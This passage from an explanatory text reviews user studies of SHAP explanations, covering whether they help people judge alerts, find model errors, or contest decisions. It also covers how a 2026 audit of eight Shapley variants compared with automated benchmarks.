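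## Do the explanations help the people who use them?

A developer may want an explanation to find faults in a model, a fraud analyst to decide whether to trust an alert, and a refused applicant to learn why they were refused. An explanation can help one of these people and be useless to the others, so a user study's results apply only to the task its participants performed.

### Agreement with people's own explanations

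Lundberg and Lee included two small user studies in their 2017 paper. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should match the one that people who understand the model would give. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, described a simple model to them and asked them to divide its output among the inputs.

In two studies, people's most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. In the first, 30 people explained a sickness score of 2 for a patient with both a fever and a cough. The score is 5 with only one of these symptoms and 0 with neither, so the Shapley value of each symptom is 1. In the second, 52 people divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The men had jointly won $1 for each correct answer by the best player, which gives Shapley values of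 $3, $2 and $0.

This suggests that people find Shapley's way of dividing credit natural. The sickness score is a weak test, because any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry gives each symptom 1 point. The prize money is a better test, because Shapley's division differs from an equal split between the two men who answered anything correctly, which would give them $2.50 each.

However, the participants already knew how the models worked, so neither study could show whether people without that knowledge learn anything from attributions. An attribution that seems natural can even mislead them. Someone who sees +1 for the cough might expect the sickness score to fall from 2 to 1 if the cough went away, but it would rise to 5.

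A more demanding test is to ask people to predict a model's output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reported in 2014 that Shapley-based attributions made people significantly better at this, in an experiment cited in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019). That is a benefit, but a person can predict a model's output correctly and still not know whether the output is right.

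### Judging whether an alert is correct

Weerts and colleagues tested this second ability by asking participants to decide whether a model's positive classifications, or alerts, were correct. Everyone saw each case's data and the model's confidence score. The researchers wanted to know whether adding a SHAP plot would help.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged a five-feature model's predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered ten cases without SHAP and then the same cases with it. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. This difference was not statistically significant, and a further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. The participants reported almost the same mental effort in both conditions.

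Participants who had already committed to an answer may have been reluctant to change it. The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each person half the cases with SHAP and the other half without. It involved 57 people, mostly graduate students, and a model with thirteen features that predicted school mathematics results. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but this is much weaker evidence of no effect, because the estimate is compatible with SHAP either halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them. The experiment also did not find that SHAP helped more when its attributions matched human intuition, which Weerts and colleagues had measured beforehand with a separate group of students.

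The explanations did change how people reasoned. For one pupil whose number of absences had a large SHAP value, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the plot mentioned the absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see it. In the first experiment, participants took an intuitive explanation as a sign that the prediction was correct, and mentally adjusted the model's confidence score when the explanation seemed odd. SHAP drew their attention to particular features but did not measurably improve their decisions. Most of the participants were students, and a professional who knows the subject might make better use of the plot.

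### Finding errors in a model

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists looking for faults. They first watched eleven people at a large technology company explore a dataset and a model of income. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, whose separate effects can be plotted directly. The researchers had built in six common problems. For instance, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. This made the predictions jump at that age.

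Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the eleven noticed the problem with age, and three noticed that the data contained education twice, which splits the credit for education between two columns. Yet the participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user checked the strange result for age with a statistical test, got the same answer and concluded, "All's good!" The plot correctly showed what the model did at age 38, and the participant was reassured about the data.

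Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. SHAP users read the plots less accurately than users of the additive model, were less confident that they understood them and found the task more mentally demanding. Across both tools, 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all.

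About half of the participants saw manipulated explanations, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or the tool, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the other participants did. Across all the groups, roughly two thirds rated the model as ready. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were more cautious about using the model.

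These results are good evidence that data scientists can misread SHAP and trust it too much. They do not show that SHAP is useless for finding errors, because every participant had one of the two tools. A group with no tool might have found fewer than 2.5 problems.

### An audit of eight Shapley variants

The 2026 study of eight ways to replace absent features did have such a control. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues took their cases from five datasets, covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. The reviewers labelled each case "risk" or "no risk". They always saw the model's score and the case's data, and in most reviews they also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". The variant used to produce the chart changed at random, and the reviewers did not know which one they were seeing.

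The table gives odds ratios for the eight variants. The ratios for correct decisions and higher confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average variant. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Source of the absent values | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear | Correct top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
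| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Whole range, all values equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Data, drawn together (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Data, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

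None of the ratios for correct decisions differs significantly from 1, but the estimates are imprecise. The highest ratio, 1.19, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The mean, conditional and altered-case variants clearly raised users' confidence without any sign of better decisions.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. That is plausible, but higher confidence is only indirect evidence of it, because a reviewer can become more confident while disagreeing with the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these effects, lists separate measures for over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), and puts self-reported trust in a different category.

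To produce explanations quickly, the study used trained networks of the kind described earlier. The last column of the table shows how often a network's top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run. The networks' approximations were worst for the two variants that raised confidence most, so reviewers became more confident after seeing explanations that often had the wrong feature at the top. This makes the warning about confidence more serious, but it also means that the study did not test exact conditional Shapley values.

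Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and they were not measurably more accurate than the others. Two thirds of the participants already knew about Shapley values, but for every dataset, most of those who reported how much they knew about its subject said they knew nothing. The null result therefore comes mainly from people who understood Shapley values better than the cases.

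### Do standard benchmarks predict usefulness?

Researchers usually compare explanation methods with automated tests because these need no participants. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the removal test described earlier and another that puts the features back. Other tests measure whether the attributions stay stable after small changes to the input, whether they differ between cases with different outcomes, and whether they are concentrated on a few features.

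The variants that scored best on these tests worked poorly for reviewers. The zero baseline did best on the removal test, but it confused reviewers and made a typical review about 16% longer. The variant that takes its baselines from cases with predictions in a chosen range was best on three other measures, including concentration, but reviewers often found it confusing. The variant that reviewers found clearest, which draws each feature's value separately, had mostly average scores.

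An analysis of individual cases pointed the same way. After accounting for the difficulty of the case and the reviewer's experience, none of the standard measures went with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations concentrated on a few features even went with lower confidence, although many researchers assume that short explanations are easier to understand. (The chart never showed more than four features, so this was not a test of short lists against long ones.)

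The benchmarks thus failed to predict how people perceived the explanations. It is harder to tell from this study whether they can predict better decisions, because the variants did not differ reliably in accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using benchmarks only to check how well an explanation reflects the model, which seems right.

The clarity ratings also depend on what the explanation is for. The variant that uses baselines with a chosen range of predictions resembles Merrick and Taly's comparison of a refused borrower with accepted applicants. The people who found this variant confusing were trying to assess risk, but a borrower who asks "why was I refused when others were accepted?" might find the same kind of comparison clear.

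### When can an explanation improve a decision?

A Shapley value is calculated from the model and the data, so it contains no outside evidence about whether a prediction is correct. It can improve a decision if it prompts people to use knowledge the model lacks or to notice something they had missed in the case.

Some explanations improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two controlled studies of people working with an AI system, and measures an explanation's value as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. All three types of explanation reliably improved accuracy when the task was to detect deceptive texts. The value of explanations was very different in the other task, judging whether a text was positive or negative. These results concern explanations in general, so they do not establish a benefit for Shapley values, but they show why a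 null result in one task should not be assumed to hold in another. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, to find out what they already know, and then choosing explanations that add to it.

The relative ability of the person and the model matters too. For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online study that used SHAP, the researchers wanted a task at which both were good but imperfect. People in a laboratory predicted the academic careers of Portuguese university students with just under 70% accuracy, while simple models exceeded 95%, so the researchers weakened the model to 73%. With the original models, most people would have done best to accept every prediction, and an explanation could have helped only by exposing the few errors.

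### What professionals think of SHAP

Interviews show whether people like an explanation, and professionals often like SHAP. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular healthcare professionals praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. The axis confused some of them at first, but a short explanation usually resolved this. They also asked for normal ranges next to the patient's values, which would help them compare the plot with what they know about the disease.

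Many of the clinicians felt that the attributions matched their clinical experience. One had expected a blood marker called NT-proBNP to matter most, and SHAP ranked it first. As in the studies by Lundberg and Lee, though, agreement with expectations doesn't show that the explanations improve decisions. A model can rely on the marker that a doctor expects and still be wrong about the patient. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also collected opinions, from ten clinicians who compared SHAP with two other methods of explaining predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. The paper acknowledges that this sample is too small for broad conclusions.

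Giving reasons to the person affected is yet another task. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Their views of SHAP plots were mixed. One called the plot "somewhat useful", another found it too difficult, and two thought it might mislead people. Some wanted more information about the individual features, and one preferred written text to plots.

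The experts considered SHAP partly suitable for customers who want to contest a decision. One argued that customers would know where to inquire further, even if they did not understand the explanation. A refused loan applicant, for example, could check whether the lender has recorded the right income. An explanation can serve this purpose without giving accurate advice on how to get approved, but it must still give the same main reasons each time, and estimated attributions do not always do so. Experts judged what customers could do with a plot, so the study is weaker evidence than a test with the customers themselves.
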